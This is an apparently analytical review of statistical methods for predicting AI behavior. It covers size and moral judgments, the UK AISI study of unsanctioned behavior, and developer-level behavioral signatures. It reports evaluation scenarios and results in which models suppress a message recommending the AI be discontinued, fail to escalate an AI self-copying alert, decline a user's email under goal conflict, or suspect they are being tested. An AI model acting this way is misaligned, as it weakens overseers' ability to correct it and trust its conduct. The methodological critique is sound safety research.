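### The effect of reasoning

In version D, reasoning reduces the distance by 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. The predicted benefit disappears at about 550 billion. This agrees with Takemoto's conclusion that reasoning helps small models most, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that reasoning helps on average. A common correction for making three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. The average effect of reasoning is still significant (p = 0.007), but its interaction with model size isn't (p = 0.025).

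These p-values may also overstate the evidence, because some of the 75 configurations are closely related. DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2 count as three data points, and the same network with and without extended reasoning counts as two. The equation has no term for a shared network. Entering every configuration twice would roughly double the χ² for the interaction, from 5 to 10, without adding any information.

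The pairs could be an advantage, though, because each network could serve as its own control. An analyst could measure how much the distance changes when the same network starts to reason, then pool those changes across networks, as Ali and colleagues pooled the effects of fine-tuning. Takemoto's regression also draws on comparisons between unrelated models, some of which developers built specifically for reasoning. Those models may differ from the others in training data and much else, so the coefficient mixes the effect of reasoning on a particular answer with the effect of training a model to reason. Experiments that vary the training directly can separate the two effects.

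### What the five families contain

Takemoto's families are DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other". They are broader than the families in scaling-law research, since all generations of Llama belong to one. Mistral's open models and the closed GPT and Claude models were also tested but have no family of their own, so they fall under "Other".

"Other" is a poor reference class because its members have in common only that they don't belong to the four named families, yet the equation gives them a common intercept and slope. Suppose Claude models were consistently closer to human judgments than their size predicts and GPT models consistently further away. These deviations would largely cancel in the group's intercept and end up in the leftover term, so an analyst would underestimate how much families differ. An evaluator predicting the next Claude model would also get an adjustment based partly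 on OpenAI's and Mistral's models.

The estimated differences between families are small. In version D, the standard deviation of the family intercepts is 0.019 on the log scale, compared with 0.091 for the leftover term. Family therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance that the covariates leave unexplained at 1 billion parameters, and about 11% at 1 trillion, where differences in slope matter more.

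Five groups, however, are too few to estimate a variance for the intercepts, a variance for the slopes and the correlation between them. The estimated correlation is exactly −1.00, the limit of its possible range, which is a common sign that the data can't support separate estimates. It implies that the five family lines all cross at a single point, at about 13 billion parameters, and there is no reason to expect this of real families. The intercepts' standard deviation also varies widely between versions, from 0.042 in version A to 0.005 in C and 0.019 in D. The study is therefore weak evidence that family has little effect.

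The evidence for an effect of size is stronger. Takemoto also fitted a separate line to each of the five groups, and all five slope downward, so the overall trend doesn't come only from differences between families with large models and families with small ones. With only 8 to 19 models per group, some of those slopes are uncertain. Each slope also combines models from different generations, and a larger Llama may also be newer than a smaller one. Adding a group's average size as a separate covariate would show whether the slopes within and between groups agree.

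Takemoto reports an exponent of 0.10 ± 0.01 from the simple regression, but the uncertainty should be somewhat larger. In version D, the slope for configurations without extended reasoning is −0.120, with a standard error of 0.016. This estimate has only about six degrees of freedom, because the slope can vary between families and there are only five. The 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to −0.08, so a tenfold increase in size would reduce the distance by between 17% and 31%.

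The trend may also be specific to this way of measuring moral judgment. Scale Labs' *MoReBench* examines how models reason about moral problems instead of how closely their choices match people's. Scale AI reports that the largest models in a family did not consistently do better on that test than mid-sized ones. A model can match popular choices while reasoning poorly about them, so this doesn't contradict Takemoto, but it is a reason not to use the exponent to predict moral reasoning in general.

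### Covariates measured with error

Developers of open models publish parameter counts, but OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't. Takemoto took size estimates for the closed models from *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024), a benchmark for finding errors in clinical notes, which got them from public articles. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, left closed models out of its analysis of size because their sizes weren't publicly known.

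Random errors in a covariate flatten its slope, because they scatter the points sideways. In a simple regression, the effect is

estimated slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + U)

where V is the variance of the true covariate and U is the variance of the errors. The published slope and R² imply that log₁₀ size has a standard deviation of about 1 in Takemoto's sample, so V is about 1. Suppose the closed models' sizes are typically wrong by a factor of three, an error of about 0.5 on the log scale, and that closed models make up a fifth of the sample. Averaged over all 75 configurations, U is then 0.05, and the slope shrinks by only about 5%.

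The estimated slope shrinks much more in a comparison among closed models alone. If their true sizes also have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, V and U are equal and the estimated slope is half the true one. Since all the closed models are in "Other", that group's slope is the least reliable of the five.

Errors that aren't random can make a slope steeper instead of flatter. People may guess that a closed model is larger partly because it performs well. If models that perform well also tend to match human judgments, these guesses will strengthen the apparent relationship between size and distance. The formula can't correct for this. The simplest check is to refit the equation to the open models alone, whose sizes are known.

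A published parameter count can still be the wrong measure. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Using the smaller count would raise DeepSeek V3's predicted distance by about a third, and it isn't clear which count is more relevant to moral judgment.

### Why release date appeared to add nothing

Takemoto found no sign that newer models of the same size match human judgments better, but cautions that 95% of the models date from 2024 and 2025. A regression can easily miss a gradual trend over such a short range of dates.

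In version B, the coefficient for date is 0.010 per year, with a standard error of 0.023. The 95% interval runs from an 8% reduction in distance each year to a 14% increase. If the true figure were an 8% reduction, three years of progress would reduce distance as much as a tenfold increase in size. The p-value of 0.76 therefore means that this sample can't detect an effect of date, though date could still have one.

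Date also stands in for other variables. Cochrane discourages regressions on year of publication because many things change over time, and a trend doesn't show which of them matters. For AI models, these include training data, methods and the developers' aims. If two developers moved in opposite directions, a single coefficient for date could be close to zero even though both had changed a lot. Detecting this would require following the trend across releases within each lineage.

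### Predicting a new model from its size

For an untested model, version A gives

log₁₀ D = 0.142 − 0.096 × log₁₀(size in billions)

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the predicted distance from human judgments is 1.14, with an approximate 95% prediction interval of 0.74 to 1.75, based on a residual standard deviation of 0.095. For 80 billion parameters, the prediction is 0.91 and the interval is about 0.6 to 1.4. If an evaluator picked one model of each size at random, the larger one would be closer to human judgments about three times out of four.

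Lineage doesn't always predict better than size. In the study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, Llama 3 8B had a distance of 0.8, while Llama 3.1 8B, the next release of the same size, had a distance of 1.6. Using the older model's distance as the prediction for the newer one would have been 50% too low, while the size equation would have been about 30% too low. By that equation, reducing a distance from 1.6 to 0.8 through size alone would take a model more than a thousand times larger.

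The intervals may be too wide for large models and too narrow for small ones, because the equation uses the same residual variance at every size and Takemoto observed that small models varied more around the line. That observation came from looking at the graph, so an analyst who wants to rely on it should let the variance change with size and test whether the fit improves.

An evaluator would learn little about a model's particular decisions even from an accurate prediction of its distance from the human average. Two models could each have a distance of 0.9 and be as much as 1.8 from each other, for example if one puts much more weight than people do on saving the greater number and the other puts much less. The human average mostly reflects participants from Western countries, so a model trained to match judgments in another region could have a large distance for that reason alone. An evaluator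 who needs to know how a new model treats pedestrians who cross illegally would have to fit a separate regression for that factor, and size might not predict it at all.

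## Capability or developer: the UK AI Security Institute's study of unsanctioned behavior

Takemoto's regression used a model's size to predict its moral judgments. An evaluator may also want to know which features of a situation make a model misbehave, and whether more capable models respond to different features. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied both questions at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *Propensity Inference*. They tested 23 models from four developers: nine from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic and three each from Google and Meta. They preregistered their questions and analysis and collected 628,653 runs.

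The models worked in 11 simulated environments, each with an opportunity for unsanctioned behavior. A model's behavior is unsanctioned when it acts on its own in a way that violates norms or people's intentions. In one environment, the model sorts a chief executive's Slack messages and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it reviews security alerts and can fail to escalate a report that an AI tried to copy itself out of the company's systems. GPT-5 classified the results using a description of the behavior specific to each environment.

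In each run, the researchers set 12 features of the situation independently at random. They called six of these features strategic because theories of misalignment predict that they would matter to an AI pursuing its own goals.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behavior |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the AI's | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
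| Whether the AI is under threat | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of filler content |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date on which the scenario is set |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

Filler content is material unrelated to the opportunity to misbehave. For example, the model may have to review six false alarms instead of two.

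### Pooling effects but not base rates

The statistical model is a logistic regression, which the team fitted with the HiBayES software:

log-odds(unsanctioned behavior) = b(M, E) + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b(M, E) is the intercept for model M in environment E, and c₁(F₁) is the effect of the first factor's value in that run. When the researchers analyze several models together, each pair of model and environment has its own intercept, but all pairs share the same factor effects. A group of six models therefore has 66 intercepts and a single effect of goal conflict. The analysis uses no pooling for the base rates and complete pooling within the group for the effects.

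The effects become odds ratios when converted from the log scale. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, puts the effect of goal conflict at roughly 1.5 to 1, depending on the group of models. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 2% rate to 3% and a 50% rate to 60%.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer these relative effects to absolute rates because an absolute rate has too many possible explanations. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found wording that could push it into almost any behavior. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping the rest of the scenario the same helps distinguish these explanations. Absolute rates also depend on how hard researchers worked to elicit the behavior. The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned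 behavior, so the team modified them until some appeared. As in the Summer 2026 study, such tuning can affect some models more than others, but here the intercepts account for much of the difference.

Tuning can distort effects too. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then delete the threat. The misbehavior rate will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they chose the wording for its results with the threat present. To limit this, the team tested each modification on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors. But goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, so the tuning may have slightly favored scenarios in which conflict produces misbehavior.

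Because the base rates are unpooled, the equation predicts almost nothing about how often an untested model will misbehave. The prior for each intercept is centered on a rate of about 5%, with a 95% range from 0.01% to 95%. Partially pooling the intercepts by developer could narrow that range. In the environment with the message about discontinuing the AI, all nine OpenAI models suppressed the message in under 1% of runs, while the three Google models did so in 13% to 25%. The researchers didn't need to pool the intercepts because they weren't trying to predict base rates.

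The pooled effects become useful once a new model has some runs of its own. If the model misbehaves in 4% of runs without goal conflict, an odds ratio of 1.5 predicts misbehavior in about 6% of runs with goal conflict, and an odds ratio of 3 predicts 11%. The evaluator still has to decide which group of models to take the odds ratio from.

Some evidence supports treating the effect of goal conflict as shared. The team also fitted a separate equation to each of the 253 pairs of model and environment. Where goal instructions or goal conflict had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. The effects of threats were less consistent. But effects in the same direction can still differ greatly in size, which the pooled equation does not allow for. Its error bars therefore reflect the very large number of runs but not the small number of scenarios.

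Goal conflict varied in only nine environments, which the team built from four base scenarios. If its effect differs between base scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the average over four scenarios has a standard error of 0.25. An estimated odds ratio of 1.5 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 2.4, however many runs there are.

### Grouping by capability

To look for trends, the researchers sorted the models into capability quartiles, based mainly on time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

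The main preregistered question was how much of the models' behavior the strategic factors explain. The answer depends on the order in which an analyst adds the two sets of factors, because some of what they explain may overlap. The researchers therefore averaged the improvement in fit from adding the strategic factors first with the improvement from adding them last:

strategic share = ((A − D) + (C − B)) / (2 × (C − D))

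A is the log-likelihood with only the strategic factors, B with only the non-strategic ones, C with both and D with neither. If the strategic factors alone improve the log-likelihood by 60, the non-strategic ones by 50 and both together by 100, the strategic share is 55%.

The share averaged slightly over half, was between 30% and 70% for most models, and showed no clear trend across the capability quartiles. The team left six of the 23 models out of this comparison because the data on them were too weak. UK AISI calls the even split somewhat arbitrary, since a different choice of factors could have changed it.

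Unsanctioned behavior depended only slightly on whether the action would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the behavior, but note that the action's consequences were often harder to notice in the scenarios than goal conflict or threats.

### Goal conflict and filler content

Of the individual factors, goal conflict and filler content had the most consistent trends across the quartiles. More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, though models varied a lot. But when the researchers looked at models one by one, they concluded that the effect of filler content varies between model families, by which they mean the four developers, rather than with capability. More filler increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's, and had mixed effects on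 OpenAI's.

If both interpretations are right, the same 23 models should be grouped in two ways. An evaluator should predict a new Claude model's response to filler from other Claude models, and its response to goal conflict from models of similar capability from any developer.

The study contains another hint that developer matters. When the team gave a model a goal, it was one of eight, such as global coordination or American interests. Models from the same developer responded to the choice of goal more consistently than models from different developers did, although the researchers found the results otherwise hard to interpret.

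Differences in how developers' models respond to circumstances don't imply differences in how often they misbehave. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often 12 models wrote misaligned emails while trading with other AI agents. Developer averages were 15% for Anthropic, 11% for OpenAI and 12% for Google, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Models from the same developer differed much more, with an average standard deviation of 10 points. The study concludes that developer isn't the main variable.

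Comparing those two standard deviations exaggerates the contrast, because averages of three to five models vary less than individual models. Even if developers didn't differ, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points by chance. The observed 2.2 is well below that, so these data show no sign of a developer effect on the rate, though three developers are too few to rule one out.

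### How developer and capability overlap

The capability quartiles contain very different mixes of developers:

| Capability quartile | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All of Meta's models are in the lowest quartile and all of Google's are in the second lowest. The top two quartiles contain only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A difference between quartiles can therefore come from capability, the mix of developers or both.

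Suppose capability did not affect sensitivity to goal conflict, but the odds ratio was 2 for every Anthropic model and 1.2 for every other model. Averaging the log-odds in each quartile would give odds ratios of about 1.3, 1.2, 1.7 and 1.5. An analyst who saw only those four numbers could easily conclude that more capable models are more sensitive.

Similarly, an apparent trend in the effect of filler content across the capability quartiles looked more like a difference between developers. Capability is hard to rule out here too, because Meta's negative effect could be typical of weak models and Google's near-zero effect typical of middling ones. The best evidence against that explanation comes from the upper quartiles, where Anthropic's models responded to filler in a consistent direction and OpenAI's models of similar capability didn't.

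The capability quartiles are themselves partly defined by developer and release date. METR hadn't measured every model, so the team placed the unmeasured ones according to their release date and the capabilities of other models from the same developer.

Comparing the third and highest quartiles avoids the worst of the overlap between capability and developer, since both contain only Anthropic and OpenAI models. But the boundary between these quartiles is blurry. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists original time horizon estimates of 86 minutes (95% interval 44 to 144) for Claude Opus 4, in the third quartile, and 94 minutes (48 to 165) for o3, in the highest.

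Looking for trends in 12 factors also makes it likely that one will appear by chance. If the four quartile estimates for a factor fell in random order, they would steadily rise or steadily fall one time in twelve, so about one of 12 factors with no real trend should show this pattern. Preregistration doesn't remove the problem, because the registered question was which factors, if any, had a trend.

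### Three Claude models and one environment

Goal conflict had particularly large effects on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is in the third capability quartile and the other two are in the highest. All three are recent, fairly capable and made by Anthropic, so their sensitivity could be common to recent models, to capable models or to Anthropic's models, or it could be specific to this generation of Claude.

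Much of their effect came from one environment, in which a user tells the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behavior. Haiku 4.5 failed to send it in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 53% and Opus 4.5 in 14%. All three almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, and about three-quarters of runs had a conflict, so their failure rates in those runs must have been about 79%, 71% and 19%.

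In many of these runs, the model asked the user for clarification before sending the email. In one transcript, Sonnet 4.5 warned that reopening the decision could endanger a partnership worth about $50 million, then asked whether to go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues think the change in behavior may be benign, because a tenser situation gives a model more reason to check with the user. If so, the model may be readier to ask questions rather than more willing to pursue conflicting goals.

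This environment reveals almost nothing about the sensitivity of most OpenAI models, because seven of the nine never failed to send the email. The researchers weighted the data so that each model counted equally, but the models still don't influence the estimated effects equally, because a model that never misbehaves provides little information about what makes it misbehave more. GPT-5, for example, showed no unsanctioned behavior in 10 of the 11 environments, so its contribution to the highest quartile's estimates comes almost entirely from the remaining one.

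As a check, the team repeated the analysis without the four environments in which unsanctioned behavior was most ambiguous, including the one with the email about chips. The effect of goal conflict became much smaller in the top two quartiles, while the results for the bottom two hardly changed. The team had never varied goal conflict in two of the four environments, and it attributes most of the change to removing the chip environment.

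This is good evidence that the trend depends heavily on one scenario, but weaker evidence that it depends on the Claude 4.5 models, because the check removed environments but no models. Still, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had by far the highest rates in the chip environment, so they probably account for much of the trend. Refitting the quartiles without the three Claude 4.5 models would test this directly, and the transcripts and code are public.

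The Claude 4.5 models were also the most likely to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the scanned transcripts and Haiku 4.5 in 46%, compared with 9% for Opus 4.1. Goal conflict raised the odds of such suspicion by up to a factor of two, so some of its effect on behavior may come from models reacting to an apparent test. In one run, Haiku 4.5 recognized the test and declined to take part, which counted as unsanctioned behavior because the model hadn't escalated the security incident. The team considered estimating how suspicion affects behavior, but the data provided little evidence.

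### A different measure of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Järviniemi and colleagues plotted each model's strategic share against this index instead of using quartiles, and again found no strong trend. That supports their conclusion about the balance between strategic and non-strategic factors. They didn't report the same check for goal conflict, the factor where they do suggest a trend.

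The index would probably change the conclusions about goal conflict. Based on the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the four quartiles average about 129, 142, 142 and 148. The middle two are tied, so a difference between them in sensitivity to goal conflict would be hard to attribute to general capability. The mix of developers does change between them, from three Google models and no Anthropic ones in the second quartile to four Anthropic models and no Google ones in the third. The index can also reverse the order of individual models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the second quartile, scores 146, while Claude Opus 4.1, in the highest, scores 144.

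The measures may disagree partly because time horizons are based mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the second component of benchmark scores, mentioned earlier, separates models that are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, from models that are better at vision and math. The five models furthest toward the agentic end are all Claude models. This component is only borderline significant, but it suggests that a ranking based on agentic tasks will tend to favor Anthropic's models. If so, the choice of capability measure partly determines how strongly capability and developer are confounded.

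Many of the index's scores come from models run with long reasoning, while Järviniemi and colleagues used default settings. A model's score may therefore overstate its capability in their environments.

### Estimating both groupings at once

An analyst doesn't have to choose one grouping for all 12 factors. The crossed equation from the beginning can describe effects as well as rates:

effect of factor k on model i = μ(k) + β(k) × capability(i) + a(k, d) + e(k, i)

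μ(k) is the factor's average effect, β(k) is how much the effect changes with capability, a(k, d) is developer d's deviation and e(k, i) is the individual model's own deviation. For filler content, β(k) might be near zero and the developer deviations large. For goal conflict, it could be the other way around. An evaluator could then predict a new model's response to each factor from whichever grouping matters for it.

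Comparing the 23 models could partly separate the effect of capability from that of developer. Developer accounts for a little over a third of the variation in their index scores, mostly because Meta's models score so low, and the rest is variation within developers. But more than half of the variation within developers comes from two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, which date from 2024 and score far below their developers' other models. An estimate of β(k) that compares models only within developers would therefore rely heavily on how those two differ from their successors, which also had newer kinds of training.

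Järviniemi and colleagues describe a related improvement in a footnote. Each model would have its own general sensitivity to each factor, and its sensitivity in each environment would vary around that value. A very large sample from one environment would then count as only one data point about the model's general sensitivity. They decided against this approach because precise estimates would require many more environments than they could build. In *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a member of the team calls the experimental design "rigid and restrictive" and says that building environments is laborious.

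The researchers are more confident about effects on individual models than about trends or differences between models. They say such comparisons are particularly difficult because models differ in capability, training methods, base rates and awareness of being tested, and they don't consider their findings on these comparisons conclusive. Testing models with the missing combinations of developer and capability would help more than testing the same 23 models again. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on Epoch AI's index, higher than any model in the study, so testing it would show whether a highly capable Google model reacts to goal conflict as the recent Claude models do.

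## Grouping by developer: do companies leave a common mark on their models?

In the UK AISI study, the effect of filler content seemed to vary by developer. A developer's models could well have something in common, since the same company chose their training data, methods and goals. The Summer 2026 experiment had too few models to settle the question. It tested twelve, and the estimated variance between developers was zero in one scenario and large in another. Other researchers have looked for a common mark by measuring many behaviors in the same models, which produces much more data without increasing the number of models.

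### Developers' ranks on 14 scales

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 behavioral scales. Each test item is a short scenario with a blank, which the model fills by choosing one of five options scored from 1 to 5. One scale measures how readily a model defers to users who claim status, for example by mentioning that they are a chief executive. Another measures false balance, which means presenting two sides as equal when the evidence clearly favors one.

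On 14 of the scales, one end counts as a failure. Bosnjakovic ranked the developers on each of these scales by their models' average score, then measured how well the rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's W:

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of scales and n is the number of developers. To get S, the analyst adds up each developer's ranks across the scales, subtracts the average total, and sums the squares of these differences. W is 1 if the developers rank in the same order on every scale, and averages 1/m if the orders are random.

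The 14 scales gave a W of 0.527 (p = 0.000006), which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.49 between pairs of scales. The p-value implies that the ranking covered five of the six developers. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the scales, and Meta came fifth on 10.

Three other scales measure a model's lean on contested topics, and neither end of these scales is correct. One measures how strongly a model presents economic inequality as a moral crisis. W was 0.289 (p = 0.48) on these three scales. Bosnjakovic concludes that developers differ consistently in how well their models resist failures, but not in ideological lean.

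Three scales are too few to show that ideological lean is inconsistent. Even if the three agreed with one another as closely as the other 14 do, W would be about 0.66 and the p-value about 0.09. The two values of W also aren't directly comparable, because random orders give an average W of 0.33 with three scales and 0.07 with 14.

### When the same models answer every scale

The same models answered all 14 scales, and each developer had only about three models. If one model does badly on everything, it lowers its developer's rank on every scale, even if the developer's other models are ordinary. The usual p-value for W doesn't account for this, because it assumes the scales are independent judges.

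Suppose developers have no effect, but models that do badly on one scale tend to do badly on the others. Averages over any fixed set of models then have the same correlation between scales as individual models' scores. The next table shows the expected W for five developers and 14 scales if scores are normally distributed.

| Correlation between scales across models | Expected W with no developer effect | Usual p-value for that W |
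|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.000005 |

A correlation of 0.6 would be enough to produce the published result without any developer effect, and even 0.3 would typically look highly significant.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of the same units as new units. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In Bosnjakovic's study, the units are the models, and additional scales are further measurements of the same models.

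*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) gives direct evidence that individual models are consistent across scales. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or moral each word is. Kriegmair and Wulff removed the ratings that all the models shared and each model's general tendency to rate high or low. A model's remaining deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from other models' deviations. Word ratings are very different from sycophancy, but they show that a consistent pattern across scales can come from single models.

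Bosnjakovic's scales also overlap in content. Five of the 14 measure kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. False balance appears twice, the second time with the ends of the scale reversed and new test items. OpenAI did best on both versions, Anthropic came second and Meta did worst. This is good evidence that the direction of the scale doesn't matter, but because both versions measure the same behavior, it doesn't show that the developers rank the same way on different behaviors.

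### Reassigning models to developers at random

A permutation test would show how much of the agreement comes from single models:

1. Keep each model's scores on all the scales together.
2. Assign the models to developers at random, keeping the number of models per developer the same.
3. Recalculate the developers' averages, their ranks and W.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often W reaches 0.527.

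If one weak model does badly on every scale, it will lower the rank of whichever developer it is assigned to in each shuffle. The shuffled data will then often have a high W too. If high values of W are rare in the shuffled data, the real developers' models must have more in common than random groups do.

Each model's scores must stay together, because shuffling the developer labels separately on each scale would destroy the correlation between scales and bring back the original problem. Kulkarni, Wang and Bertozzi (2022), in *Analyzing nested experimental designs*, give the same advice for laboratory work. If researchers treat wells of cells and take several images of each well, they should shuffle the treatment labels among wells, not among images.

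Having few units limits how small the p-value from such a test can be. With three wells for each of two treatments, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. But eighteen models could be grouped in about 190 million ways if each developer had three.

A significant result still wouldn't show why a developer's models are alike. Bosnjakovic points out that the developers' line-ups aren't matched for capability. Anthropic's includes a flagship model, while Google's consists mostly of its smaller Flash models. An analyst could allow for this by exchanging labels only between models of similar size. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes such restricted shuffles, as well as shuffles that move all of a unit's observations together. But with 18 models, restricted shuffles would leave some groups with few labels to exchange.

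### How much single models matter

Bosnjakovic's results suggest that a single model can strongly affect its developer's ranking. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters moves Meta from third place to fifth on some scales. Meta's models span 0.51 to 1.19 points, depending on the scale, while Anthropic's span 0.05 to 0.22.

Variation between developers is also about as large as variation within them, with a ratio between 0.84 and 2.09 depending on the scale. A developer can therefore have a stable average rank while its individual models differ widely, so Bosnjakovic recommends testing the specific model someone plans to use and treating the developer's record only as a prior.

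The same paper compares successive generations of models, and repeated measurement is a problem there too. Newer models scored lower (better) in 26 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.00003), but those comparisons come from only four pairs of models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The newer model did better on most scales in all four pairs, so a two-sided sign test that counts each pair once gives a p-value of 0.125.

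Related models can cause a similar error when researchers measure how much AI models agree with one another. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) avoids it by including only one model from each series in that comparison. Using one model per developer gave similar results. This is a sensible way to measure agreement across the industry, but it removes the data needed to tell whether related models are alike.

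### Cooperation in strategic games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from economics. Ten of the games measure cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

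Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An analysis of variance on the 25 published rates only weakly supports Affonso's claim that developer is the dominant predictor. Developer accounts for 40% of the variance. Grouping the models at random, with the same group sizes, would account for 25% on average, and for 40% or more about one time in eight. The estimated standard deviation is about 10 percentage points between developers and 18 among models from the same developer.

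Cooperation rates varied widely within developers partly because they changed between generations. OpenAI's fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend held for every later model, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36%. Few of OpenAI's models are close to the company's average of 30%, so that average is a poor basis for predicting its next model.

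Affonso also compared the texts in which the models explained their choices. The analysis represents each text by how often it uses various words, giving rare words more weight, and averages a model's texts to give it a position. A silhouette score then measures whether models from the same developer are close together:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance to models from the same developer, and b is the distance to other developers' models. The score is near 1 if a developer's models form a tight, separate group, near 0 if the developer label makes no difference, and negative if other developers' models are closer.

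The overall score was 0.001, which means almost no clustering by developer. That score doesn't show that one developer's models, Anthropic's, did resemble one another. Their average score was 0.48, compared with −0.60 for OpenAI's. Distances between models from different developers were 1.33 times as large as distances between models from the same developer, but removing Anthropic reduced the ratio to 1.0.

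This coherence appears in the models' explanations but not in all their choices. The next table gives the cooperation rates for the three developers with at least six models. The averages and standard deviations come from the individual models' rates, and the averages differ slightly from Affonso's own developer averages.

| Developer | Models | Average cooperation | Standard deviation across models |
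|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 60% | 16 points |
| OpenAI | 8 | 30% | 21 points |
| Google | 6 | 35% | 19 points |

Anthropic's models vary nearly as much as the others because they fall into two groups. The four Sonnet and Opus models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time, with or without extended reasoning.

Part of that gap comes from the design of the experiment. The Sonnet and Opus models played only against fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other AI models, many of which defected. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its opponent had defected. At these rates, the gap between Haiku and Opus 4.6 would have been about 17 points instead of 31 if Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's did. This adjustment is rough because a player's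 own moves also influence how often its opponents cooperate.

### Whether some developers' models are really more alike

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method of training models on written principles may make them more consistent, but notes that the data can't establish a cause. A simpler explanation is that the line-ups differ, since any developer's models will look more alike if researchers test only its recent ones. All six Claude entries belong to the 4.5 and 4.6 generations, and two of them are the same model with and without extended reasoning. OpenAI's eight range from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4 and include two very small Nano models.

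That explanation fits Bosnjakovic's results less well, because the Anthropic models go back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still score very similarly. However, Meta's much larger spread depends heavily on one small model, and Anthropic's line-up may not include one as weak. The difference in spread between the two companies could therefore be partly due to the model sizes they offer.

How alike a developer's models are also depends on the behavior. In the training-run scenario of the Summer 2026 experiment, the five Claude models intervened in 10% to 65% of runs, while OpenAI's two models intervened in 25% and 35%. So Anthropic's models are not always the more predictable ones.

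Other studies have found little clustering by developer or family. *REGARD* (2026) grouped 19 models by the emotional tone of their answers and how often those answers were generic, and model family didn't predict the groups. YandexGPT, for instance, was in the same evasive group as two Qwen models and one Mistral model. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), individual models answered questionnaires in recognizable patterns, but the clusters didn't simply match developers.

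Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, found some resemblance within product lines. They had 16 models write interpretations of 15 fictional psychotherapy cases and measured how much the models' texts differed. Texts from models in the same line, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed about half as much as texts from models in different lines.

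The 95% interval for that ratio is narrow, from 0.44 to 0.50, but it comes from resampling runs, and only five lines had two models. In a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed values, five random pairs would be this similar about one time in 25. Two models could also be equally far from the consensus while disagreeing with each other, so the measure doesn't show that siblings interpret the cases the same way.

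### Giving each developer its own variance

If developers do differ in how much their models vary, a single group-level variance is wrong for most of them. It gives too little weight to the group average for a consistent developer and too much for an inconsistent one. The solution is to let τ, the standard deviation among a developer's models, depend on the developer:

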